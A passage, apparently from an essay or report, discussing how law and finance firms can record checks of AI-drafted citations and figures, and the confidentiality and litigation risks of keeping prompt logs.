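| Who checked it, and how | J. Ortiz read the full bulletin and searched for later OCC documents, December 2 | P. Lind confirmed the year and units in the filing and redid the sum, December 2 |

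The passage field would have exposed the problem in the Delaware brief, because the *Perconti* opinion contains no passage that could have been entered for the claim. The field for later changes matters just as much in the legal entry above. The claim about the April guidance is correct, but a bank that read only that sentence might conclude that the OCC had nothing for examiners on generative AI. In the financial entry, an analyst can use the same field to see which figure to recalculate if the company restates its costs.

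The last field needs a description of the check, since "verified" could mean anything from reading an opinion to clicking a link. For example, the OCC prepared its framework with the help of AI and states in a footnote that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. Readers can tell from this that someone took responsibility, but not who that was or what they compared with the sources.

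Recording the model version helps a firm find related errors, although it doesn't help anyone decide whether a claim is true. If a version turns out to confuse fiscal years, the firm can search its records for every figure that version supplied. The firm should keep the original answer as well as the prompt, because running the prompt again may produce a different answer.

Good records could also supply some of the evidence that Williams finds missing. Suppose a firm checks 1,200 citations in 40 AI-drafted briefs and records that 18 were false. At least 1.5% of the citations were then false, and the rate may be higher because reviewers miss some errors. The firm can break this figure down by model and type of error, though it would not include omissions. Several firms could pool such counts without sharing client documents.

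At two minutes per entry, keeping the record would add an hour to the work on a brief with 30 citations. That would cut the saving in the earlier example from two and a half hours to one and a half. Software could fill in most of the fields, but the person who did the check should fill in the last one.

### Confidentiality and disclosure

Prompts often contain sensitive information that the finished document does not. A lawyer may describe a weakness in the client's case that is left out of the brief, and an analyst may paste in figures that a company has not yet published. If a firm stores every prompt, a hacker could steal this information or an employee could misuse it. FINRA also warns that AI agents may unintentionally store or disclose confidential data.

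An opponent in a lawsuit may also ask for the logs. In *Assini v. Hayward*, a June 2026 decision that Williams cites, a New York trial court held that a litigant's prompts had conditional protection as trial preparation material. A court can generally order disclosure of such material if the other side shows a substantial need for it and can't get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. A dispute over false citations could create that need, because the log may be the only evidence of what the lawyer asked for and whether the tool gave a warning.

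New York treats the prompts of its own judges and court staff as institutional records, subject to audit and disclosure. This policy is easier to justify for a public body than for a lawyer who owes clients confidentiality.

These risks give firms a reason to keep as few records as possible, but deleting records is also risky. FINRA notes that using generative AI can trigger its recordkeeping rules, and a party to a lawsuit generally can't destroy relevant evidence. A firm that deletes everything also loses its best proof that it checked the AI's answers.

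A firm could reduce the conflict by keeping the citation record separate from the prompt log. An entry like those in the table reveals little that a reader couldn't work out from the finished document, so the firm could share it with a client or a court fairly safely. The prompts could stay in a restricted system with a fixed retention period.

A citation record can also hurt the firm that keeps it. If it shows that a reviewer marked a case as unsupported and the firm cited it anyway, a judge will find it hard to believe that the error was an oversight. This gives the firm a strong reason to fix every failed check, but may also tempt reviewers not to record failures.
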